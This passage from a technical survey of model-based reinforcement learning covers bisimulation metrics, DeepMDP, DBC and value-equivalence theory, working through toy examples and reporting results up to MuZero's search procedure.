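Castro dropped the maximum over actions. Fix a policy π, and let r^π(s) and p^π(·|s) be the expected reward and the next-state distribution when the agent follows π from s. The policy-specific distance satisfies

d_π(s,t) = |r^π(s) − r^π(t)| + γ W( p^π(·|s), p^π(·|t) ),

where the Wasserstein distance uses d_π as its cost. The bound becomes |V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d_π(s,t). Under the optimal policy of the example, an agent at x = 0 switches and an agent at x = 1 stays. Both arrive at x = 1, so after the first reward gap of 1 nothing separates them and the distance is 1. This equals the difference in their values.

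The bound can be looser. The distance between x = 0 and u is 1.8, although both states have value 9. At x = 0 the agent receives 0.9 less reward than at u on the first step and 0.1 more on every later step. These differences cancel in the values, but the distance adds their absolute sizes.

The numbers are smaller, but the bound now covers only V^π. Two states can be at distance zero under one policy and very different under another. Suppose that u gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.9, and that the policy always stays. The agent then never earns anything from either x = 0 or u, so their distance is zero. An agent that merged them could no longer distinguish a state worth 9 under the best policy from one worth nothing. Merging states at distance zero is therefore safe for evaluating the policy but not for improving it, and the distance changes with the policy.

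When both the process and the policy are deterministic, each next-state distribution puts all its probability on one state, so the Wasserstein term reduces to the distance between the two next states. Castro used this in two algorithms. The first samples pairs of transitions and raises its estimate for a pair of states whenever a sample gives a larger number, and its estimates converge to the exact distances. The second trains a neural network to output the distance from descriptions of two states.

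Castro checked the network against exact distances on a grid world of 31 states, then applied the policy-specific version to trained agents on three Atari games. In Space Invaders, the estimated distance from the opening frame was low at the start of new levels and peaked when the player destroyed an alien. The frames furthest from the opening frame were typically those just before the player's death. The Atari evidence is qualitative because nobody could compute the true distances there.

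### DeepMDP and the size of the bound

Castro's network takes a description of the state as given. Gelada and colleagues had meanwhile approached the problem from the side of the latent model. A DeepMDP is an encoder with latent rewards and transitions, trained to make two losses small:

L_R(s,a) = |r(s,a) − r̂(φ(s),a)|, and

L_P(s,a) = W( distribution of φ(s′) after a true step, p̂(·|φ(s),a) ).

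These two quantities measure how far the model is from reward preservation and transition consistency. If both are zero for every state and action, the model meets the two conditions exactly.

Let L_R and L_P without arguments be the largest losses over all states and actions. The bound also needs a smoothness constant K, the most that the latent value function can change per unit of distance between latent states. For any policy that chooses actions from the latent state,

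|Q^π(s,a) − Q̂^π(φ(s),a)| ≤ (L_R + γ K L_P) / (1 − γ),

where Q̂^π is the action value computed in the latent model. One step of prediction contributes an error of at most L_R from the reward. The misplaced next state contributes at most γ K L_P, because a value function with slope K changes by at most K times the transport cost. The same errors recur at each later step, discounted by γ, and the geometric series gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

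Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that latent states are one unit apart, that both losses are 0.01, and that γ = 0.9. Values lie between 0 and 10, so K can be as large as 10. The bound is then (0.01 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.01) / 0.1 = 1, a tenth of the possible range. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the horizon is ten times as long, and the same losses give a bound of 100, which is a hundred times as large. Values then lie between 0 and 100, so the bound is as wide as the whole range. Halving both losses would halve the bound.

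The bound can also be far larger than the actual error because it does not account for errors cancelling. In the altered three-state model from the first section, "stay" at x = 1 gives a reward of 1.9 and leads to u, and every deterministic policy keeps its true value. With latent states one unit apart, that model has a reward loss of 0.9 and a transition loss of 1. For the optimal policy, the bound is about 26, while the actual error is zero.

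Nobody can measure the largest loss over all the states of a large process, so Gelada and colleagues prove a local version. It uses the average losses over the states that a policy visits to bound the policy's average value error over those states. The guarantee is weak for rarely visited states. A related bound limits the difference in value between two true states, using the distance between their codes and the losses divided by how often the policy visits each state.

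Gelada and colleagues also connect the losses to bisimulation. The bisimulation distance between two true states is at most a constant times the distance between their latent states, plus a term that goes to zero as the losses do. With zero losses, states that share a latent state are therefore bisimilar, in agreement with the theorem of the previous section. Because this is only an upper bound on the bisimulation distance, two bisimilar states may still lie far apart in the latent space, so a DeepMDP with zero losses can represent the lamp. The result also requires the latent transitions to be smooth enough that one step never multiplies the distance between two nearby latent states by 1/γ or more, which Gelada and colleagues acknowledge is a relatively strong assumption.

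Their first experiment, DonutWorld, rewards an agent for running clockwise round a circular track that it observes as a 32 × 32 greyscale image. A DeepMDP with a two-dimensional latent state recovered the two coordinates of the agent's position. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress the image and reconstruct it, produced a less meaningful layout even when its reconstructions were nearly perfect. A second version had four identical tracks, and the agent could not leave the one it started on. The DeepMDP's latent state became almost independent of the track. No term in the losses required this merging, so it came from the training and the architecture.

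During training, the optimiser tended to settle early on a constant encoder, which has zero transition loss. In DonutWorld, the reward loss moved it away from this solution after a few thousand steps. Gelada and colleagues report that this was often much harder in Atari games.

On Atari they added the model's losses to the training of C51, an agent that learns the distribution of returns directly, so that the model and C51 shared an encoder. They did not use the model to plan. The added losses improved scores on nearly all of 60 games. Predicting the next latent state helped more than reconstructing the current frame or predicting the next frame. The design of the transition network made a large difference, and a single convolutional layer worked best. Castro pointed out that encoders trained this way were not guaranteed to satisfy the theory. The Atari scores are evidence that the losses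 help an encoder learn useful features, but they do not establish that the latent model matched the game.

### Training the encoder to reproduce the distance

A DeepMDP's latent distances bound the bisimulation distance without being equal to it. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder to make the two equal. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), takes pairs of observations from the agent's experience and minimises

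( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W( p̂(·|z_i,a_i), p̂(·|z_j,a_j) ) )².

Here z_i and z_j are the two latent states, ‖z_i − z_j‖ is the distance between them, and p̂ is a learned transition model that outputs a normal distribution. The last two terms are the policy-specific distance, computed with the model's predictions. If two images lead to the same rewards now and later, the loss pulls their latent states together, however different the images look. The agent learns its policy from the latent states with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that does not plan, and uses the transition model only to train the encoder.

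Zhang and colleagues prove that if the policy keeps improving, the target in this loss converges to the distance for the optimal policy. Their value bound resembles that of Ferns and colleagues, with an extra term for how far the encoder's distances are from the true ones.

They tested the method on simulated robots controlled from camera images, with three kinds of background. With the plain default background, SLAC, a competing method that reconstructs images, generally did best. When drifting coloured circles filled the background, DBC maintained its performance while that of the other methods began to decline. With clips of natural video as the background, DBC did substantially better than the other methods. An encoder trained with the circles also worked on natural video without further training. This is what the criterion predicts, since the background is a distractor, like the lamp.

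In a second test, a simulated car drove on a highway with 20 other vehicles, under changing weather and light. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps.

| Measure | Soft actor-critic from images | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that covered 100 metres | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Mean distance driven (metres) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Crash intensity | 4604 | 1958 | 2673 |

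DBC drove furthest, but DeepMDP's crashes were less severe. Each of the three encoders failed to cover 100 metres in most of its episodes, so none had mastered the task.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the encoder keeps everything that influences the original reward, directly or through later states, so it can be reused for a new reward that depends on a subset of the same factors. An encoder trained while a simulated figure learned to walk also supported learning to stand and to run. By the same argument, that encoder would not help a robot pick up objects, because the original reward did not train it to encode them.

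### Explosion and collapse

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes several ways in which the DBC loss departs from the theory. The loss uses a different Wasserstein distance because that one has a simple formula for normal distributions. It measures latent distance one way on the left of the equation and another way inside the Wasserstein term. It also replaces the true transitions with learned ones. Together these changes break the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique distance exists.

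One consequence is that distances can explode. Under the true transitions, no distance can exceed the largest reward gap divided by 1 − γ, which is 10 in the example. But a learned transition model may predict latent states outside the region that the encoder produces. The distances between predicted states then exceed the limit, the encoder spreads its codes further apart to match, and the next predictions land even further out. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong observed this on Cartpole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, after modifying it to make rewards rare. To prevent it, they confine both the codes and the predictions to a ball whose diameter is the theoretical limit.

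Even with perfect learning, the policy-specific distance itself can cause the opposite failure. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that the distance between any two states is at most the largest gap between rewards under the current policy, divided by 1 − γ. Early in training on a task with rare rewards, the agent may have earned zero reward everywhere it has been. The correct distance is then zero for every pair of states, and the encoder maps them all to one point. This extends the earlier merger of x = 0 with the unrewarded u to the whole process. A policy that reads only the code must then act the same way everywhere, which makes the missing reward harder to find. DBC's convergence proof assumes a steadily improving policy, and that assumption fails in this case.

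They counter collapse with two additions. The agent gets an extra reward wherever its transition model predicts badly, which drives it into unfamiliar states and creates reward gaps. The encoder must also preserve enough information to infer the action taken between two successive latent states. In the example, this second requirement would make the encoder keep x, because "switch" and "stay" affect x differently, but would not make it keep the lamp. It would also make the encoder keep anything else the agent can control, even things that never affect reward, so the repaired encoder follows the bisimulation distance less closely.

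In the Cartpole test they shrank the range of angles that earns reward to 1% of its normal size and appended random numbers to the observation as distractors. DBC failed at every level of distraction. Soft actor-critic alone solved the task when there were no distractors but failed when there were many. The version with the ball and the extra rewards solved it at every level. On Mountain Car, where a weak engine must rock a car up a hill, every method without the extra rewards stayed near zero. DBC with the extra rewards but without the ball was unstable and also failed.

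On two simulated robot tasks with camera images, the repaired method beat DBC with and without video backgrounds. Without the backgrounds, it only roughly matched soft actor-critic. The strength of the additions was set by trial and error, and in some runs all codes ended up near the edge of the ball.

### Guarantees an agent can check

The bounds so far contain quantities that an agent cannot observe. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) aim to estimate them from experience. They take a policy already trained by another method and use its behaviour to learn a model with a finite number of latent states and a simplified policy that acts on those states. A model checker, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a finite process, can then compute, for example, how likely the simplified policy is to reach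 a failure state. This result holds for the latent model, and the bounds are needed to extend it to the real process.

They first extend the local results of Gelada and colleagues from values to bisimulation distances. They treat the true and latent processes as one larger process, so they can measure the distance between a true state and its latent state. This distance is small on average if the average losses are small over the states that the simplified policy visits. Under the same condition, two true states with the same latent state are also close to each other, unless the policy rarely visits them.

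The next step is to estimate the losses. The reward loss is an average that the agent can compute as it goes. The transition loss is harder, because it compares whole distributions and the agent sees one next state per visit. Delgrange and colleagues use a larger quantity that needs only what the agent sees:

the average over steps of 1 − p̂( φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), a_t ).

This is the probability that the model assigned to latent states other than the one that occurred. To know both losses to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs ln(4/δ) / (2ε²) steps. With the values used in their experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, that is about 33,400 steps, regardless of the size of the state space. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Successive steps of a single run are usually correlated, so the real requirement may be higher.

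The substitute also penalises randomness that the model describes correctly. A perfect latent model of the switch and lamp that keeps all five states has a true transition loss of zero. But it gives each lamp setting probability 1/2, so the substitute is 0.5 at every step while the agent is at x = 0 or x = 1. For the three-state model without the lamp, the substitute is zero. It therefore favours models that leave out unpredictable distractors, but a high value need not mean that the model is wrong.

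Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks, including Cartpole and a lunar landing simulation, with latent states of 9 to 16 bits. The simplified policies eventually earned about as much reward as the originals. The estimated reward loss stayed low, and the estimated transition loss settled between 1/5 and 3/5 in most cases. Those transition losses are too high for the guarantee to be useful over long horizons. For the discounted probability of reaching a goal, the bound is γ/(1 − γ) times the transition loss. At γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 1.8 on the average error in a quantity that cannot exceed 1. With that loss, the bound falls below 1 only when γ is below about 0.83. The true losses may be smaller, since the substitute used to estimate them overstates them, but the agent cannot determine by how much.

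Training minimised a stand-in for the transition loss, so progress on the training objective did not by itself tighten the guarantee. Without special measures, the encoder also collapsed, to two latent states on Cartpole. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) put the bisimulation bounds directly into the objective. The new objective minimises the transport cost between the behaviour of the original policy in the real process and that of the simplified policy in the latent model, with penalties that include the local losses. This method produced simplified policies up to ten times faster, generally with better latent models, and without the earlier measures against collapse. Delgrange and colleagues then used the latent models to verify properties about the time until failure. The guarantee still covers only the simplified policy, in the states it tends to visit.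 It also assumes that the process is ergodic, meaning that its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts.

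## Value equivalence: judging a model by its Bellman updates (2017–2022)

DeepMDP's transition loss penalizes every error in the predicted next state, even one that doesn't affect any value. In a separate line of work, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) trained the model to produce accurate value updates. Their paper, *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that estimating the full next-state distribution is unnecessary because it ignores the decision problem and the algorithm that will use the model.

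### Value-aware model learning

A planner with a value estimate v uses the transition probabilities only to average v over the possible next states. The value-aware error of a model at a state and action is the error in that average:

| Σ_s′ ( p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a) ) v(s′) |.

If this error is zero everywhere and the rewards are correct, the model can replace the environment when the planner computes a Bellman update, as *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) points out.

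The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. A model of the switch and lamp could have the true rewards and the true effect of each action on x, but predict that the lamp is off after every step. This frozen-lamp model gives probability zero to the lamp being on, which happens half the time, so its KL divergence is infinite. Yet its value-aware error is zero in every state for any v that ignores the lamp.

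A small KL divergence guarantees a small value-aware error. Farahmand's *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning* (2018) shows that the error is at most √(2 KL) times the largest absolute value of v. The converse is false, because when v is constant, every model has a value-aware error of zero, however large its KL divergence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies this point to recurrent state-space models trained by likelihood, which learn image detail that has nothing to do with reward.

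The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know v before it has planned, and it needs the model to plan. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski dealt with this by choosing a set F of functions that the planner might produce and guarding against the worst of them. Their loss is

the average over observed (s,a) of max_{v in F} | Σ_s′ ( p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a) ) v(s′) |².

Finding the worst function while also fitting the model is hard unless F has a simple form, such as all weighted sums of some fixed features. Farahmand therefore dropped the worst case and used the value estimates that planning generates. Planning starts from an initial estimate v₀ and updates it to v₁, v₂, and so on. Each update only requires the model to give the right average of the current estimate, so the algorithm refits the model to that estimate before each update. In the switch-and-lamp process, none of these estimates depends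 on the lamp, so the algorithm never has to model it.

Farahmand bounds the squared error of one round by the smallest value-aware error of any model in the chosen class, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The class can therefore exclude the true dynamics with little harm, as long as one of its models has a small value-aware error. The proof assumes known rewards, independent samples and fresh data in each round.

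The worst-case error over F equals the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions when F consists of the functions v in the second definition of that distance, as *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows. For a smaller set F, the Wasserstein distance is only an upper bound on this error, according to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026). DeepMDP's transition loss is thus a value-aware loss that penalizes errors in the expected value of every smooth function, including many that no planner would compute.

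### Which models are value equivalent

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* turned this loss into a relation between models. Take a set of policies Π and a set of functions F. Two models over the same states and actions are value equivalent with respect to Π and F if

T_π v = T̃_π v, for every π in Π and every v in F,

where T_π and T̃_π are the Bellman operators of the two models.

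Each pair of a policy in Π and a function in F tests whether the model's Bellman update matches the true one, so enlarging either set can only remove models. The true model passes every test, and if Π and F contain all policies and all functions, it is the only model that does. The update for the policy "always take a" gives r(s,a) when applied to the zero function, and r(s,a) + γ p(s′|s,a) when applied to the function that is 1 at one state s′ and 0 elsewhere. A model that matches both results for every s, a and s′ therefore has the true rewards and transitions. With these full sets, if the agent can't represent the true model, no model it can represent passes every test.

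Much smaller sets have the same effect. The average of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their averages, so a model with correct rewards that passes the test for v₁ and v₂ also passes it for every weighted sum of them. It is therefore enough to test a basis, a set of functions whose weighted sums include all the others.

The rewards do have to be correct. In the altered three-state model of the first section, "stay" at x = 1 gives a reward of 1.9 and leads to u. This model matches the true update for a function with value 10 at x = 1 and 9 at u, because both updates give 10. If we double the function, the true update gives 19 and the altered one 18.1. When the rewards can be wrong, the weights must add up to 1.

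Policies combine in a similar way, but separately at each state. Every policy for the switch mixes "always stay" and "always switch" in proportions that may vary from state to state, so a model that matches the true Bellman updates for those two policies matches them for every policy. In general, it is enough to check one policy per action.

The paper also measures how fast the class shrinks. Suppose the rewards are known. The transitions of a process with |S| states and |A| actions contain (|S| − 1)|S||A| free numbers, since each state and action has |S| probabilities that add up to 1. Now test m policies, none of which is a state-by-state combination of the others, on k linearly independent functions. The dimension of the set of models that pass is at most

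|S| ( |S||A| − mk ).

The product mk appears because each new function gives information about as many actions as the policies cover. Here m is at most |A| and k is at most |S|. When both reach these limits, the bound is zero and only the true transitions remain. With fewer than |A| policies, some actions stay partly undetermined however many functions we add.

The five-state process has 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 free numbers. Take the two policies above and three functions, one for each of the groups x = 1, x = 0 and u, each equal to 1 on its group and 0 elsewhere. Their linear combinations are all the functions that ignore the lamp. The bound on the dimension is 5 × (10 − 6) = 20, but the actual dimension is 8, because the bound allows negative probabilities. The eight remaining free numbers are the probabilities that the lamp comes on after each action in each of the four lamp states. All eight are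 1/2 in the true process and 0 in the frozen-lamp model.

Passing these tests helps with planning only if the planner's successive estimates stay among the functions tested. The paper proves that if Π covers all policies and updates keep functions within the set that F generates, then planning from any function in that set gives the same result as planning with the true model. The proof needs this closure only for updates that choose the best action. In the example, when the planner starts from zero, these updates never make its estimates depend on the lamp, so the frozen-lamp model yields the correct optimal values.

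### Comparison with maximum likelihood

When the agent's models are too simple to represent the true environment, maximum likelihood can miss a good model that value equivalence finds. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with three states. Moving into s₁ gives a reward of 1, and every action in s₂ or s₃ leads to s₁. In s₁, action a stays there with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of s₁ is 7.06 if the agent always chooses a and 6.10 if it always chooses b, so a is better.

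The agent's model has one adjustable number per action, the probability of moving from s₁ to s₂, and must split the remaining probability equally between s₁ and s₃. The table shows the probabilities of moving from s₁ to s₁, s₂ and s₃.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True process | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Value equivalence | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

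Maximum likelihood estimates the probability of s₂ correctly, but the forced split then makes the model rank a below b. The value-equivalent model fits only the function that is 1 at s₁ and 0 elsewhere, because a policy's value depends only on how often it stays in s₁. It can't represent 0.6, but the nearest value it can represent, 0.5, is enough to rank a first.

The same paper compared the two methods on three larger tasks. In Four Rooms, an agent crosses a grid of 68 cells to reach a rewarded corner, and one move in ten does not go as intended. In Catch, which has 250 states, a paddle must intercept a falling ball. Cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, has continuous states. For each task, the researchers collected a million transitions with random actions and fitted the rewards the same way for both methods. They then fitted the transitions with each method, planned in the resulting model,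 and ran the policy in the real environment.

They also limited the models' capacity. In the two grid tasks, each state's next-state distribution had to be a mixture of the same k distributions, with k smaller than the number of states. In Cart-pole, they put a similar restriction on the layers of a neural network.

When F consisted of the true value functions of randomly chosen policies, value equivalence did better in both Four Rooms and Catch, especially with the tightest limits. However, the researchers computed those value functions from the real environment, which a learning agent could not do. A second set of experiments instead used functions that the agent could represent. For Catch these were clusters of nearby states, and for Cart-pole they were five randomly initialised neural networks, redrawn at every training step. Value equivalence again did much better. The rival model in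 Cart-pole was trained to minimise the squared error in the predicted next state, because the task is deterministic and the network outputs a single state.

### Agreement after many steps

An agent that plans far ahead may not need each step to be right. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm and colleagues call a model order-k value equivalent if applying its Bellman update k times gives the same result as applying the true update k times, for every policy in Π and every function in F. The definition above is the case k = 1.

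Consider a process with discount factor 0.9 that alternates between states A and B whatever the agent does, with reward 1 at A and 0 at B. A false model has each state loop on itself, with reward 0.526 at A and 0.474 at B. In both the process and the model, two updates of any function v give 1 + 0.81 v(A) at A and 0.9 + 0.81 v(B) at B. A single update at A gives 1 + 0.9 v(B) in the process and 0.526 + 0.9 v(A) in the model. The model is therefore order-2 equivalent for all functions, but not order-1 equivalent. Grimm and colleagues use such rings to prove that higher orders can admit more models. If the set F is closed under updates, a model that agrees with the process over k steps also agrees over any multiple of k, because each block of k steps agrees.

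As k grows, the starting function matters less and less, since repeated updates converge to the policy's value from any start. In the limit F drops out of the definition, and what remains is proper value equivalence (PVE):

Ṽ^π = V^π, for every π in Π.

In the alternating process, both versions give A the value 5.26 and B the value 4.74.

PVE can also be stated as a condition on a single Bellman update. A model has the right value for π exactly when its own update leaves the true value function unchanged, T̃_π V^π = V^π. Ordinary value equivalence requires the model's update to match the true update on every function in F for each policy, while PVE requires a match only on each policy's own value function. A model with a wrong reward and a wrong next state still satisfies PVE when the two errors cancel for each of those value functions, as they do in the altered three-state model.

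### Why planning is still optimal

If a model gives every policy its true value, any policy π̃ that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real process. Otherwise, some policy would have a higher true value than π̃ in at least one state. The model gives both policies their true values, so π̃ would not be optimal in the model, contradicting our assumption.

The argument compares only two policies, and every finite process has a deterministic optimal policy, so it is enough for the model to be right about deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues argue that this requirement can't be weakened without further information, because any deterministic policy we leave out might be the only optimal one, and the model could then undervalue it.

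They also emphasise that PVE, unlike one-step equivalence, generally leaves more than one model even when Π includes all policies. How much freedom remains depends on the process, and a count of equations shows when there is none. At a given state s and action a, a model has |S| unknown numbers: one reward and |S| − 1 free probabilities. Each policy that takes a in s supplies one equation,

r̃(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p̃(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) = V^π(s).

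Changing such a policy's action at a single other state t changes the value of every state in proportion to how often, with discounting, the agent visits t from that state. These visit patterns are linearly independent for different t. So if some starting policy has, at each other state, an alternative action that would change the value, that policy and its |S| − 1 variations give |S| independent equations, whose only solution is the true reward and transitions.

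If every state in a process offers a choice that matters, PVE for all deterministic policies therefore determines the dynamics. Models can differ from the true process where choices have no effect, as in the alternating process, which offers no choices. The altered three-state model satisfies PVE for all deterministic policies because both actions at u do the same thing, which removes one equation. Randomising policies supply the missing equation.

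### Diagonal moves in Four Rooms

In the best-known illustration of PVE, Grimm and colleagues used a Four Rooms grid with 104 cells, where a move goes as intended 80% of the time. They trained 120 randomly initialised models for each of several orders k, from 1 to the PVE limit. The trained models were more spread out at higher k, and so were the ones whose optimal policies worked well in the real grid.

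Grimm and colleagues then picked one PVE model at random and followed the environment's optimal policy in it for 30 steps at a time. Many of the moves were diagonal, which the real grid doesn't allow. They explain that the differences between the model and the environment must balance out, since both have the same values under every policy.

By the count above, however, the differences can't balance exactly for every policy, because the choice of direction matters in every cell of Four Rooms. Training brought the model close to proper equivalence but didn't reach it. The diagonal moves are evidence that values can be nearly right for a very large number of policies while the dynamics are plainly wrong. This may do no harm to an agent that only plans, but it would mislead anyone who reads the model's predicted path as a forecast.

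The same caution applies to their comparison of deterministic policies with all policies. Grimm and colleagues limited the rank of the models and trained them on 100,000 policies, either all deterministic or drawn from the full set. Training on deterministic policies gave better plans as the allowed rank fell, which they attribute to the larger class of models that are acceptable for deterministic policies. If both exact classes contain only the true model here, the advantage more likely comes from the kinds of small error that each training set tolerates. They also interpret the training loss of MuZero, a program that plays board games and Atari games, as a form of PVE.

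### Policies that use the lamp

When Π is restricted to policies that ignore the lamp, the frozen-lamp model satisfies PVE exactly, because each of these policies, including those that randomise, has the same value in the model as in the true environment. Grimm and colleagues also freeze the irrelevant part of the state to prove their general result about such parts.

Now add the policy "switch when the lamp is lit, and otherwise stay". The table gives its values.

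| Starting state | True process | Frozen-lamp model |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, lamp off | 5.95 | 10 |
| x = 1, lamp on | 5.05 | 1 |
| x = 0, lamp off | 4.05 | 0 |
| x = 0, lamp on | 4.95 | 9 |

In the true process the lamp lights half the time, so the agent keeps flipping the switch and earns a reward on about half the steps. In the frozen-lamp model the lamp never lights after the start, so an agent that begins at x = 1 with the lamp off stays there and earns a reward of 1 on every step.

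This one policy is enough to make the lamp relevant, even though the lamp and the rewards have not changed. Suppose a model has the right rewards and moves x correctly, but turns the lamp on with probability q. To give the policy its true value at x = 1 with the lamp off, the model must satisfy 5.05q + 5.95(1 − q) = 5.5, which holds only for q = 1/2. Whether a detail is irrelevant therefore depends on the policies that the agent might consider.

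The frozen-lamp model gives the wrong value for some deterministic policies, so the guarantee for PVE doesn't cover it. But its Q* is correct, so an agent that uses it to pick the best action in every state acts optimally. PVE for all deterministic policies is therefore sufficient for optimal planning, but not necessary. The model can still mislead a planner that compares whole policies from its current state alone. At x = 1 with the lamp off, such a planner would rate "switch when lit" at 10, the same as the best policy, but an agent that followed it would earn 5.95.

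### Guarantees for approximate equivalence

Trained models rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) introduced a tolerance ε, which allows the results of k updates to differ by up to ε in any state. Until then, the theory gave no guarantee for a model that slightly violated its constraints, or for one trained on an arbitrary set of functions.

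If a model's k-step updates of the true value functions are within ε of the correct updates, its values are within ε/(1 − γ^k) of the true ones, because the error recurs every k steps, discounted by γ^k each time. If the model's value for every policy is off by at most e, its optimal policy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2e, because the model can undervalue the best policy by at most e and overvalue its own optimal policy by at most e.

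The last step handles functions that aren't value functions. Consider all weighted sums of functions in F whose weights add up to 1 and whose absolute weights add up to at most c. Let β_c be the largest distance from any policy's true value function to the nearest of these sums. Then, for a model that is within ε for all policies and every function in F, the shortfall of its optimal policy is at most

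2/(1 − γ^k) · min_{c ≥ 1} ( cε + 2γ^k β_c ).

A larger c allows the sums to come closer to the value functions but also multiplies the error.

A simpler version applies when an agent trains on its own estimates of the value functions, each wrong by at most η. The shortfall is then at most 2(ε + 2γ^k η)/(1 − γ^k). With γ = 0.9, k = 1 and ε = 0.01, exact value functions give a bound of 0.2, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10. If the estimates are off by η = 0.1, the bound rises to 3.8. In this example, errors in the value estimates contribute much more to the bound than errors in fitting the model to them. Comparing ten steps at a time (k = 10) reduces their effect, because γ^10 is about 0.35. Even if the model's error accumulates to 0.065 over those steps, the bound is about 0.41.

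The general bound is too loose to be useful for the frozen-lamp model. Let F be the set of all functions that ignore the lamp, so that ε = 0. Some policies that use the lamp have value functions 0.82 away from the nearest function in F, and the bound comes to about 29, although the largest possible value is 10 and the true shortfall is zero. The bound is this loose because the theorem must cover every policy, including those a sensible planner would never choose.

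The bound suggests a trade-off. Adding functions to F reduces β_c, but a model with limited capacity then fits each function less well, which increases ε. Grimm and colleagues looked for this effect in Four Rooms by varying the model's rank and training it on between 1 and 19 random functions. For some of the low-rank models, fewer functions led to better plans, which the earlier experiments had not shown. A model with limited capacity can therefore do better by fitting a few functions accurately than by fitting many roughly.

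### How value equivalence relates to bisimulation

Bisimulation groups the states of one process, whereas value equivalence compares two models over the same states. Grimm and colleagues therefore consider the two criteria fundamentally different in scope, since bisimulation guides the choice of a representation and value equivalence guides the choice of a model once the agent has a representation. A latent model requires both choices, and in that setting we can compare the criteria directly.

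Let φ be an encoder and v any function of the latent state. One-step value equivalence for action a then requires, in every state s,

r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(φ(s′)) = r̂(φ(s),a) + γ Σ_z′ p̂(z′|φ(s),a) v(z′).

If this equation holds for every action and every function v of the latent state, setting v to zero gives reward preservation, and setting v to 1 at one latent state and 0 at the others then gives transition consistency. Conversely, those two conditions make the equation true for every v. One-step equivalence over all functions of the latent state is therefore the same requirement as the two conditions together, which make the encoder's groups a bisimulation, though not necessarily the coarsest one.

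With fewer tests the implication runs only one way.

| What the latent model gets right | Must the groups be a bisimulation? |
|---|---|
| One-step updates for every action and every function of the latent state | Yes |
| The value of every policy that acts on latent states | No |
| One-step updates for every action, but only for V* | No |

A bisimulation with correct latent rewards and transitions meets all three conditions. The earlier example of the three loops with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 shows that the second condition doesn't imply bisimulation. A latent model can merge the two states that lead into the loops and send the merged state to the 0.5 loop. Every policy keeps its true value, although the two states are not bisimilar.

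Bisimulation guarantees correct values only for policies that act the same way in every state of a group. The frozen-lamp model has the true rewards and the true probabilities of moving between the groups of the coarsest bisimulation, but it gives the wrong value for the policy "switch when lit".

The set of functions that are constant on groups of states also meets the closure condition exactly when the grouping is a bisimulation. If each action's update keeps these functions constant on groups, updating the zero function shows that states in a group share rewards, and updating a function that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere shows that they share the probability of reaching that group. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes value equivalence as more general than bisimulation because it can exploit structure where no grouping of states is apparent.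 The paper's three-state example doesn't establish this, since s₂ and s₃ have the same rewards and next state and so are bisimilar. The altered three-state model is a better example because no two states of the true process are bisimilar, so the freedom to alter the model can't come from merging states.

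## What MuZero's model preserves (2019–2025)

MuZero is the best-known system whose model is trained only on quantities that planning needs. DeepMind introduced it in 2019, and it learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without access to their rules. Its training sets no target for the latent state. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues write in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) that latent states can represent whatever helps to predict rewards, values and decisions.

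### The model and its loss

MuZero has three networks. The representation network, or encoder, maps recent observations to a latent state z₀. On Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the actions taken with them. The dynamics network deterministically maps a latent state and an action to a reward and the next latent state. The prediction network takes any latent state z and returns a value v(z) and a suggested policy, called the policy prior.

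To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of latent states from z₀. Each simulation walks down the tree, at each node taking the action with the largest

Q(z,a) + c · prior(a|z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z,a)).

Q(z,a) is the average return found so far through action a, N counts visits, and c changes very slowly with the number of visits. The second term directs the search towards actions with high prior probability and few visits. At the end of each path, the dynamics network adds one new latent state, whose predicted value updates the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, the agent picks a real action with probabilities based on how often the search tried each one.

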